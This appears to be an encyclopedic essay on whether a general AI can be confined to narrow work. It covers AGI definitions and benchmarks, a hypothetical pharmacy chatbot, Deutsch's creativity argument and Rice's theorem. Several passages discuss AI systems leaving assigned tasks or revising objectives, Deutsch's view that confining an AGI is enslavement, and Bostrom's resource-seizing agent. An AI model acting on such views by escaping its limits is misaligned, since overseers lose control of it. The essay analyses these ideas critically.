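# Whether general intelligence entails unbounded scope across tasks

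## The claim that a general mind cannot be kept to narrow work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general ability, often measured against human ability. Researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, but they usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is competent in one domain or a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples of narrow AI systems that rank web search results, classify animal species or play chess. Today's chatbots run on general-purpose models, each a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks, whether or not it counts as AGI.

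Many forecasts about AGI assume that a system with general intelligence, including creativity, could take on any task, so nobody could keep it to a narrow use. On this view, if a company installed the system to answer letters, it would sooner or later do something else, or somebody would make it do so. If the assumption is right, selling a general system as a tool for one job would not confine it to that job. If it is wrong, a developer could build one very broad system and still deploy it for small, separate jobs.

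People tend to state the assumption as a single thought. Laid out in full, it has four steps:

1. A general system can learn any task.
2. It therefore has competence in every task, or will soon gain it.
3. With that competence it will act outside its assigned task, or people will use it outside that task.
4. So nobody can confine it to a narrow use.

The argument moves from what a system could learn to what it can do today, then to how it behaves, and finally to whether limits on its use will hold. The words "general" and "scope" are loose enough to cover all four subjects, so the steps seem more closely connected than they are.

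### Where the idea comes from

René Descartes published a precursor of this claim in 1637. Part Five of the *Discourse on the Method* proposes two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a real person. First, the machine could not arrange words to reply to the sense of whatever people said to it. Second, although it might do several things as well as a person, or better, it would fail at others. Descartes argues that reason is "a universal instrument which can serve in all sorts of encounters", while a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each action, and in practice no machine could hold enough arrangements for all the events of life. He did not take great skill at one task as evidence of a mind, and gave the example of a clock, which keeps time more accurately than any person can.

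Descartes, then, treated breadth as evidence of reason, whereas the modern claim is that general intelligence implies breadth. The modern claim is also stronger than his, because an instrument that *can* serve everywhere need not be used everywhere. Nothing in the passage suggests that a person with reason would refuse to spend a working life making clocks.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued that a machine could be such an instrument. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that a "physical symbol system" has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". Such a system is, roughly, a working computer that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. By general intelligent action they meant the same scope of intelligence as people show: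 "in any real situation behavior appropriate to the ends of the system" can occur, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

That definition is more modest than it may sound, because it includes limits and takes the system's ends as given. A system with one dull end could satisfy it by pursuing that end sensibly in every situation it met. And by "sufficient" Newell and Simon meant that a large enough symbol system "can be organized further" to show general intelligence. A large enough computer has that potential even if all it does is run a payroll.

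Simon had made bolder claims two decades earlier. In a chapter on his work, Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote his 1957 announcement to the Operations Research Society of America that "there are now in the world ...". In the same address he predicted that, in the foreseeable future, machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had taken on. By the end of the 1960s, however, most researchers had put general intelligence aside for a while and were working on particular problems, and later on ones with economic value.

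### A general-purpose model at a pharmacy counter

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the senses of "scope". Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant for its website on another company's general-purpose model. This arrangement is ordinary, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar customer-service chatbot to illustrate how companies deploy AI.

The model's developer begins with pretraining, the stage that takes the most computing power. The model learns patterns from an enormous quantity of text, and often from pictures and audio, while the training process adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The developer isn't yet thinking about pharmacies, and the model learns about sonnets, bookkeeping and the names of antihistamines from the same mass of data.

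Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is further training on additional data, to suit the model to a particular task or make it more useful in general. The pharmacy might pay for fine-tuning on its own file of customer questions and approved answers, or decide it isn't worth the money.

The pharmacy will almost certainly write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the software places before every conversation. This one tells the assistant to answer questions about opening hours, repeat prescriptions and over-the-counter products, to send any question about doses to a pharmacist, and to decline everything else. Unlike fine-tuning, a system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and only adds to the text the model receives.

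The finished product combines the model with a chat window, perhaps a link to the stock database, and perhaps a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. If the pharmacy also gives the assistant tools for placing orders and booking appointments, and lets it pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, the assistant becomes an agent. Before choosing a model, the chain may have compared several on a benchmark, a standard test with a fixed set of tasks and a score. A good score on medical questions is evidence of how well the model answers those questions under test conditions, but it doesn't establish how the assistant will treat a customer who wants to talk about something else.

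### Four senses of scope

A system's *learnable scope* is the set of tasks it could learn to perform given enough time, memory and data. For the pharmacy's model, this set is large, and nobody could list it. With suitable training, it might learn to forecast demand for flu vaccine or help read medical scans.

*Present competence* means the tasks that the system can perform now, without further training. This too extends far beyond the work of the pharmacy counter. The model can draft a cover letter, find the fault in a short program and explain a tenancy agreement in Portuguese. It keeps these abilities under the pharmacy's system prompt, although the pharmacy never asked for them. But the model may have no information about the chain's new loyalty card.

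*Conduct* is what the system does or attempts while running. Suppose a customer pastes in a child's algebra homework. If the assistant solves it, its conduct goes outside the assignment. Declining keeps its conduct narrow and leaves its competence in algebra unchanged.

*Permitted use* means the tasks that a developer, a customer or the law allows a system to be used for. The customer here is the pharmacy that bought the service. The three may set different limits. The developer's terms might allow help with homework while the pharmacy forbids it, and the law might reserve certain decisions about medicines for a licensed pharmacist, whatever the two companies agree.

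These kinds of scope do not nest neatly inside one another, with learnable scope as the widest. If someone asks the assistant for the right dose for a ferret, it may confidently give a wrong one, and its conduct then goes beyond both its competence and its permission. Or the pharmacy may permit it to check for interactions between rare drugs, which it does badly. Permission depends on rules, which can allow more or less than the assistant is able to do.

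Parts of this scheme already exist in the literature under other names. The distinction between competence and conduct is close to the one Bengio and colleagues draw between "capabilities", meaning the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and "alignment", meaning its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions. The distinction between learnable scope and present competence appears in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether they require an AI that can learn to do tasks or one that can already do them.

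### What each step needs

The first step of the argument, from "general" to "can learn any task", depends on what "general" means. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system "general-purpose" if it can perform a variety of tasks. They count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related jobs such as predicting how proteins interact. This definition doesn't imply that AlphaFold 3 could learn any task. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. That makes the step true by definition, but it still has to be shown that an actual system qualifies. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as average performance across a range of tasks. A high average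 describes what a system can do now and leaves open what it could learn.

A general system may be able to learn any task given enough time, memory and data, but someone or something has to supply these before it can do the task. Being able to learn any one task also doesn't mean being able to do every task. As Goldfeder and colleagues observe, people often call human intelligence general because it can specialise in any given task, be it medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. Yet someone who could have become a doctor or a plumber has usually become one of them at most. This point is weaker for software, because a developer can copy a model and train each copy for a different job, but the result may be many specialists rather than a single system that does everything. An agent that could find its own data and buy its own computing time would be a more serious case, though whether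 it gets the chance depends partly on what its owners let it access.

A capable system can end up doing work outside its assignment in two ways, and proponents of the claim usually conflate them. The system may stray on its own, which requires some tendency to pursue things nobody asked for. Or a user may ask for something outside the assignment and the system may comply. The algebra homework is an example of the second. A parent with a deadline asks for help, and the model complies because its training has made it helpful, not because it has some hidden ambition.

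The second route is hard to close because a system with a narrow purpose can still face a wide range of situations. Newell and Simon remarked that where tasks are limited in scope, the full variations in the environment "can be accurately foreseen". That is true of a chess program, which only ever receives chess positions, but not of a chat window on a public website, such as the pharmacy's, where people can type anything they like. Bengio and colleagues call such settings "open-ended domains", in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way that people might use a system.

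The claim that nobody can confine a general system requires a much stronger premise than that the system sometimes goes outside its assignment. It requires that no available combination of training, instructions, filters, restricted tools, human supervision and law will hold the system well enough. How well is enough depends on the stakes. If a pharmacy's assistant solves a homework problem once in ten thousand conversations, that matters little, but an unauthorised change to a prescription at the same rate would be a serious failure. Whether the limits hold well enough also depends on which part of the product enforces them. A model that ignores its system prompt can still give a customer bad advice, but it has no ordinary way to alter prescription records if the pharmacy has never connected it to them.

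Someone can therefore accept the early steps and reject the later ones. A system may also fall well short of universal learning ability and still be hard to keep to its job, though forecasts mention this possibility less often. To stray from its job, the pharmacy's assistant needs only some algebra and a tendency to comply with requests. So showing that no system is truly general would not, by itself, show that anyone can confine existing systems.

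### The main positions

The physicist David Deutsch defends the strongest form of the claim. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he holds that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", so it could learn to win at chess and could equally choose not to. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and co-author of Goldfeder et al., rejects the premise and maintains that human intelligence is itself specialised. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replies that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Others argue that sufficiently hard work in one field requires broad ability, so anyone who wants an excellent specialist will end up with a generalist. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the long-term future of technology, accepts that AI may become very broadly capable and proposes that people obtain that capability through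 bounded tasks, each with a defined result and limited time and resources.

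## How generality is defined and measured

People who argue about whether a general system can be confined often have different systems in mind. Goldfeder and colleagues sort published definitions of AGI by whether a system must already do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

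Together the two questions give eight possible meanings. These range from a system that could learn today's paid jobs given time, which might be an ordinary product in a few years, to one that can do anything immediately, which would be far beyond any known technology. Neither question concerns conduct or permitted use, although a few definitions address conduct separately.

### Every computable task

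The widest range belongs to a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to a group of researchers who needed a title for a book, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), and he later co-founded DeepMind. In a 2007 paper, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything in which an agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards, such as a maze, a chess game or a simulated stock market. Their formula is:

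Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its actions.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with total reward capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the value the agent achieves in μ: the total reward it can expect to collect there.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
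- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted values, and the result, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

If the shortest program for an environment is 3 bits long, the environment has a weight of 1/8, and an agent that achieves a value of 0.5 there adds 0.0625 to its total. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of less than one millionth, so even perfect play there adds almost nothing.

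This definition does not imply that an intelligent agent can do everything. The formula assigns a score to every agent, including one that acts at random. An agent could be hopeless at any one complicated task, such as tax law, and lose a negligible amount of its score. But an agent that fails across the simple environments cannot score well.

Goldfeder and colleagues read the measure as one of ability rather than adaptability. That seems only partly right, because the agent must work out which environment it is in while collecting its reward, so a slow learner scores lower. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Chess, for example, would count as a simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it.

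### Learning new tasks

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured as "skill-acquisition efficiency" rather than skill. He defines this efficiency over a scope of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. If two programs play a card game equally well, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. This assumes that its designers did not build good strategy into it (priors) and that the game differed equally from what each program had met before (generalisation difficulty).

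Anyone using Chollet's definition of intelligence has to specify the scope of tasks it covers. A program could learn board games extremely efficiently and still learn nothing else. Chollet calls even human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense.

The latest of his tests, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that OpenAI supplied. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026) attributes the difference to OpenAI's software, which let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and carry forward a compressed record of what it had explored. Wu takes the lower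 score as closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher one as the ability of a complete, tuned system.

Astra wrote its own software libraries during play, according to the consultancy Forrester in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but "the learning dies with the run". The range of tasks a system can learn is therefore an imperfect guide to what it can do now. A system may pick up a new game within minutes and be no better prepared for it the next day, unless somebody saves what it learned.

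### Human tasks and paid work

Other definitions take people as the standard. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in *Levels of AGI*. One side of the grid is performance, in six steps:

- no AI
- emerging: equal to an unskilled adult or somewhat better
- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- virtuoso: at the 99th percentile
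- superhuman: better than everyone

The other dimension, generality, has two categories, narrow and general. A general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A strong chess engine is therefore superhuman narrow AI. The leading language models of the time counted as emerging AGI, and as Bakshi notes, Morris and colleagues judged that no deployed system had reached competent AGI.

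Morris and colleagues give a system a general rating at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a system can rank as competent AGI and still have large gaps. They treat autonomy separately. Greater ability makes more autonomous uses possible, but people choose how much autonomy to give, and for some jobs they may sensibly choose very little.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes an AI agent by four separate properties: its autonomy, its efficacy (how far it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. Generality has five levels, from a system with a single speciality to one with a range like a person's. In this scheme, a system can be highly general whether or not it acts on its own. A chatbot that only answers questions has a great deal of generality but very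 little autonomy, while a driverless taxi has the reverse.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wu interprets this to mean that the systems must cover a broad range of work, do it better than people, and need little supervision. The word "most" allows for jobs that the systems cannot do. The word "systems" arguably also allows for a large collection of specialists that together do most of the work, which would be even further from a universal mind. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could finish the list of tests, because the economy keeps producing new kinds of work.

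All these definitions need a pass mark, and the choice of pass mark changes how broad a system looks. According to Huxiu, Astra can handle tasks of about 12 hours on its own if it needs to succeed only half the time, but only 70-minute tasks if it has to succeed 80% of the time. A company that needs reliable work would find the same model much narrower than one willing to check everything and discard half.

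### Ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed test. It counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones. A standard list has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes, and derive ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

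| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The questions are often simple, such as what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, or what address the user mentioned earlier in the day. The test mostly measures what a system can already do. Long-term memory storage is an exception, because it measures whether a system can learn something new and retain it, and both models scored zero on it. A new employee with this deficit would arrive every morning with no memory of the previous day. Their employer could leave them written notes, much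 as software companies do for their models, but the deficit would still limit what they could learn on the job far more than a poor sense of rhythm would.

These totals are for models from 2023 and 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its scores from the original table. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that a current model would score higher, at least on reasoning. So 57 is a poor guide to how close current AI is to 100.

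The procedure also leaves the tester considerable discretion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes rules for judging claims about AGI, says the approach has a stable foundation because nobody can revise the underlying theory of human abilities to suit a particular product. But the tester can still choose the domain weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining the scores. It is also unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted may pass.

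### Combining the scores

How general a system appears can depend on the rule for combining its scores across domains. Suppose system A scores 90 in each of ten domains, while system B scores 100 in nine and 0 in the tenth. Both average 90, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores' product) and the minimum are 90 for A and 0 for B.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
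| A: 90 in all ten domains | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B: 100 in nine, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B with 1 point in its weakest domain | 90.1 | 63.1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

An average allows strength in one domain to make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this rewards specialisation. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory and learning does on durable storage, so a complete failure in one limits overall ability. He instead calculates a range of means, from the ordinary average to ones that penalise weak domains much more heavily, and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7 on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24.

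The stricter measures also have a weakness, shown in the third row of the table. One more point in B's worst domain lifts its geometric mean from 0 to 63, though B has hardly changed. Fourati's calculation has the same sensitivity. He replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, so he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true value is 0.

Weights can matter just as much. If the tenth domain counted for 1% of the total instead of 10%, B would average 99 and beat A. An average also doesn't show whether a system fails on easy or hard tasks. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems might have the same average even if one misses only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They would plot success against difficulty and call a system more general if it succeeds consistently on easier tasks and its success rate then falls sharply as tasks get harder.

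The right rule depends on the question. B would be the better choice for the pharmacy's text assistant if its zero were in auditory processing, but a very poor one if it were in reading. The minimum is the relevant score for the claim that a general system can take on any task, because being unable to do anything in one domain is enough to refute that claim about the system's present competence. But none of these rules can show that B will never learn the tenth domain.

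### Definitions with unlimited scope built in

| Definition | Do or learn | Range of tasks | Unlimited scope by stipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do, while learning | All computable environments | No, the score is a weighted total |
| Chollet | Learn | Whatever scope the user states | No |
| Bakshi | Learn | Any domain | Yes, for learnable scope |
| Hassabis, replying to LeCun | Learn | Anything computable | Yes, for learnable scope |
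| Morris and colleagues | Do, including learning skills | Most non-physical human tasks | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Do | Five levels, up to a human range | No |
| OpenAI | Do | Most economically valuable work | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly do | Ten domains of human cognition | No |

Two entries make the first step of the argument true by definition, both by combining "learn" with "any". Bakshi describes his definition as Legg and Hutter's, refined by Chollet's emphasis on learning. It is stronger than either, since Legg and Hutter only add up a score and Chollet leaves the range of tasks to be specified. Anyone may define the term this way, but then no finite set of tests could establish that a real system qualifies.

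The definitions marked "No" have the advantage that testers can gather evidence that a system meets them, but a system that passes has shown only the breadth that the test covers. It is a mistake to establish that a system is AGI on one of these definitions and then draw conclusions that follow only from an unlimited one. This is easy to do because the same person may use both kinds. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis describing AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", but in his reply to LeCun he means the capacity to learn anything computable. A system could meet the first description without having that capacity.

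No definition in the table justifies the second step, from being able to learn to already being competent at everything. A definition could do so by requiring a system to do every possible task well at once. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that requirement as unachievable with finite resources, based partly on a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Whether AGI already exists

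Whether current AI counts as generally intelligent depends heavily on the definition. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026 by four academics then at the University of California, San Diego, argues that current language models already have general intelligence. It starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson's account for the university, the four academics look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They arrange the evidence in three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that models had reached the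 first two, which is more than most people manage.

Chen and colleagues, who argue that AGI has arrived, say that general intelligence requires neither universality nor autonomy. No person can do every cognitive task, they argue, and people lack some abilities that other species have, such as an octopus's independent control of eight arms. On autonomy, they draw a comparison with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quote this comparison.

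Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this redefines the term. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that success on known tests is weak evidence of it because developers can train for those tests. They add "autonomous goal-directed behavior" to the original criteria and object that language models lack persistent goals. They do not discuss what this addition implies for scope. If autonomy is part of the definition, every AGI will act on goals of some kind, so part of the argument's third step is true by definition.

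Some of their evidence quickly became outdated. They wrote that models struggled with long tasks and with novelty, but Huxiu describes Astra working for days across different kinds of work, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are hard to explain as recall of old answers. Their conceptual objection does not depend on those examples.

Philosophers commenting at Daily Nous raised other objections to the definition. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human tasks, yet call it a human-centred bias when critics ask for tasks that need a body. Tim Maudlin argued that no list of tasks could be enough, because an enormous look-up table could in principle produce all the right answers with no intelligence at all. His objection matters a great deal to whether a machine thinks but less to whether a company can confine it, since a look-up table that gives good advice on any subject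 would present much the same problem at the pharmacy counter.

The argument resumed when OpenAI released Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing, though he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026). According to Wu, ARC Prize, whose test had supplied some of the best evidence, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

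Forrester agreed with Huang, using a definition it had published a year earlier, and concluded that Astra was "competent AGI". Forrester uses that term for a system that can act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. In Morris and colleagues' grid, the same term is the name of a level at which a system does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult.

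## Deutsch's argument that creative minds have no fixed limits

David Deutsch bases his case for unlimited scope on creativity rather than test scores. He argues that a mind that can create new explanations has no fixed limit on what it can come to understand, and that nobody can hold such a mind to a set purpose without crippling it. He developed the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in the essays "Creative Blocks" (2012), which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in a shortened version, and "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019).

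The book centres on the idea of a universal explainer, Deutsch's term for a being that can create an explanation of anything that can be explained. He thinks that people are universal explainers and that an AGI would be one too. The Deep Dish's *Book review The Beginning of Infinity* describes this ability as one that a being either has or lacks. On this view, an AGI might think faster or remember more than a person, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand. Deutsch bases part of his argument on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can run whatever another can, given enough time and memory.

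### The argument step by step

Put together from the three works, the argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. A mind creates explanations by guessing and then criticising its guesses. Nobody can pour them in from outside, and no procedure derives them from observations.
3. A mind's objectives are ideas too, so the same guessing and criticism can replace them.
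4. Closing off any ideas in advance would damage the ability to create explanations.
5. So an AGI has no specifiable functionality, meaning that no fixed, testable criterion defines a successful output for a given input.
6. Such a program is a person, and anyone who tries to fix its thinking is enslaving it.

Deutsch illustrates this with chess. A chess engine searches the tree of possible continuations for one that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from further narrowing the search to promising branches. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could refuse to play, drop a winning line halfway through for a more interesting one, or invent another game. The engine cannot have such ideas, and Deutsch holds that this inability is the means by which it plays.

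Deutsch does not apply this argument to existing AI. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he made the point in one of his talks that AI, as a computer program, is "the opposite of AGI". In the 2019 essay, he remarks that humiliating tasks would not harm Siri, Apple's voice assistant. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a pharmacy cannot limit its chatbot to questions about prescriptions. Applying the argument to a particular product would first require showing that the product creates explanations in Deutsch's sense.

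### Whether creativity comes in degrees

Deutsch's definition of general intelligence is as open-ended as Bakshi's, and a critic could decline to use it. Deutsch's claim that explanatory creativity is all or nothing is harder to dismiss. If it were false, a system could have explanatory creativity only in algebra, and that creativity would be poor evidence of its scope.

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel offered a cat as a counterexample. The cat works out that pressing a door handle will open the door, climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, with no other cat to copy. That looks like a guess followed by a test. Since cats do no science, perhaps creativity can be bounded, and perhaps human creativity is bounded too.

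Deutsch replied that the cat needs no creativity, because its genes supply a very sophisticated program that produces suitable behaviour even in places no cat has ever seen. A wolf chasing a rabbit copes with a new arrangement of trees, and the same program would lead another wolf to do the same thing. A dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself, because its program has no step for briefly making matters worse to get free.

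This explains the cat without showing that bounded creativity is impossible. Repeatable behaviour doesn't show that a program is uncreative either, because Deutsch allows that an AGI might be deterministic, in which case two identical copies in identical circumstances would have the same new idea. He seems to care whether the knowledge arose in the genes or in the individual's own thinking. Observers will often find that hard to tell, especially with a language model, which starts out with knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing.

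His account of guessing and criticism faces a similar difficulty. In "Creative Blocks" he imagines asking programmers for software that produces new explanations of dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravity. He could not give them a list of acceptable answers, because whoever wrote the list would already have created the explanations. In the LessWrong forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader objected that a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against existing data. Another replied that this would be as unworkable as a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves.

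Both readers have a point. A person can sometimes specify a test without knowing what will pass it, such as whether a key from an unlabelled heap opens a lock. But fitting the data is a weak test of an explanation, since any number of bad hypotheses also fit, and Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that any criterion picks out the true ones. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check each step of a proof, so a programmer can specify exactly what would count as success without knowing how to achieve it.

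### Thoughts and actions

Of Deutsch's premises, the one about objectives most directly connects intelligence with conduct. "Objectives are ideas like any others," Deutsch writes, and a mind creates and improves them as it goes along. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described nearly the opposite danger. As Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Bostrom imagined an AI agent that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing material to do it. That agent will use any means to reach a goal it never questions, whereas Deutsch's AGI could ask whether the hypothesis was worth proving. Either might go beyond its assignment, but a safeguard against one would do little about the other.

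An AGI that can revise its objective might also never do so. People can reconsider almost any commitment, yet many keep the same trade, religion or football club for life. The premise therefore implies that an AGI might abandon its task, but we can't tell from the argument how likely that is.

Deutsch argues for leaving all ideas open because nobody can know beforehand which ones a new explanation will need. Any ban is therefore risky, but some bans do far more harm than others. Being unable to think about prime numbers would ruin a number theorist's work but might not affect a pharmacist's for years.

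Deutsch argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, prehistoric cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that in a typical generation nobody invented anything, even though these people had the full mental potential of universal explainers. If he is right, human societies held creative minds within very narrow limits for far longer than any company will need to. Deutsch considers this suppression monstrous and thinks it left people unable to solve unexpected problems, but neither objection shows that confinement fails. His warning in "Creative Blocks" that "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever" is little help to a forecaster if "forever" can mean hundreds of thousands of years.

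Deutsch's argument concerns limits on thought, not limits on action. During a shift, a human pharmacist may compose music in her head, doubt the value of antihistamines and plan to resign, and still dispense only what the law allows. Her contract governs what she does at the counter, and the drug cabinet stays locked whatever she thinks. An AGI in the same job could be able to consider any idea, as Deutsch requires, without having access to the prescription database.

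Deutsch accepts limits of this kind. He expects that some AGIs will commit crimes and suggests that courts could fine them, which would reduce their access to physical resources. In the interview *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he pointed out that an AGI wanting to run a copy of itself on a second computer would need somebody to buy that computer. When Patel asked about dangerous pathogen research, Deutsch agreed that halting it until laboratories met a safety standard could in principle be reasonable.

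Deutsch rejects building a mind that cannot consider leaving its job. An AGI with rights could resign, as a human employee can. His position therefore allows a general mind to do a narrow job if it consents, but the employer has no guarantee that it will stay. A customer who wanted a dependable tool would find that a serious drawback.

Thought and action are also harder to separate when the work consists of ideas. An AGI that advises customers acts by telling them things, so filtering its advice requires judging the ideas in it. But the filter only restricts what the AGI may tell those customers, and the AGI can still think about the ideas it blocks.

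The final premise, that an AGI is a person, makes the argument a moral one. Deutsch writes that taking away the computer an AGI program is running on would be murder, or at least false imprisonment or slavery. If he is right about an AGI's status, a company has a strong reason not to confine one by force. Someone who ties moral status to the capacity for suffering might disagree, and would want to know whether a program that explains things also feels anything. Even if companies have a duty not to confine an AGI, that duty does not make confinement impossible.

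### Rice's theorem and what it leaves provable

Deutsch adds that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state which thoughts it will never have, except by running it. He cites no theorem for this, but a well-known result in computing appears to support him.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. Take any such property that some programs have and others lack. By the theorem, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. The reasoning is short enough to follow with an example, the property of never printing the word "poison":

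1. Suppose that a perfect checker for this property exists.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "poison" if P ever finishes.
3. Q prints the word if P finishes, and otherwise never prints it.
4. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes.
5. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

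The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs. It leaves a great deal that people can prove:

- **Particular programs.** A program whose only instruction is to print the digit 7 will never print "poison". Programmers can also write much larger software in a disciplined way that makes such proofs possible.
- **Limited runs.** Anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for a million steps.
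- **Machines with finite memory.** A sealed computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle somebody could check them all, although for any ordinary computer the number is hopelessly large.
- **Enclosed programs.** Suppose that a small outer program passes on a message from a large inner one only if the message is a legal chess move. If the inner program has no other outlet, an engineer can prove that nothing but legal chess moves will come out, without understanding the inner program at all.

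The enclosed program is a mathematical version of the locked cabinet, because the proof concerns what gets out and does not limit what the program can compute.

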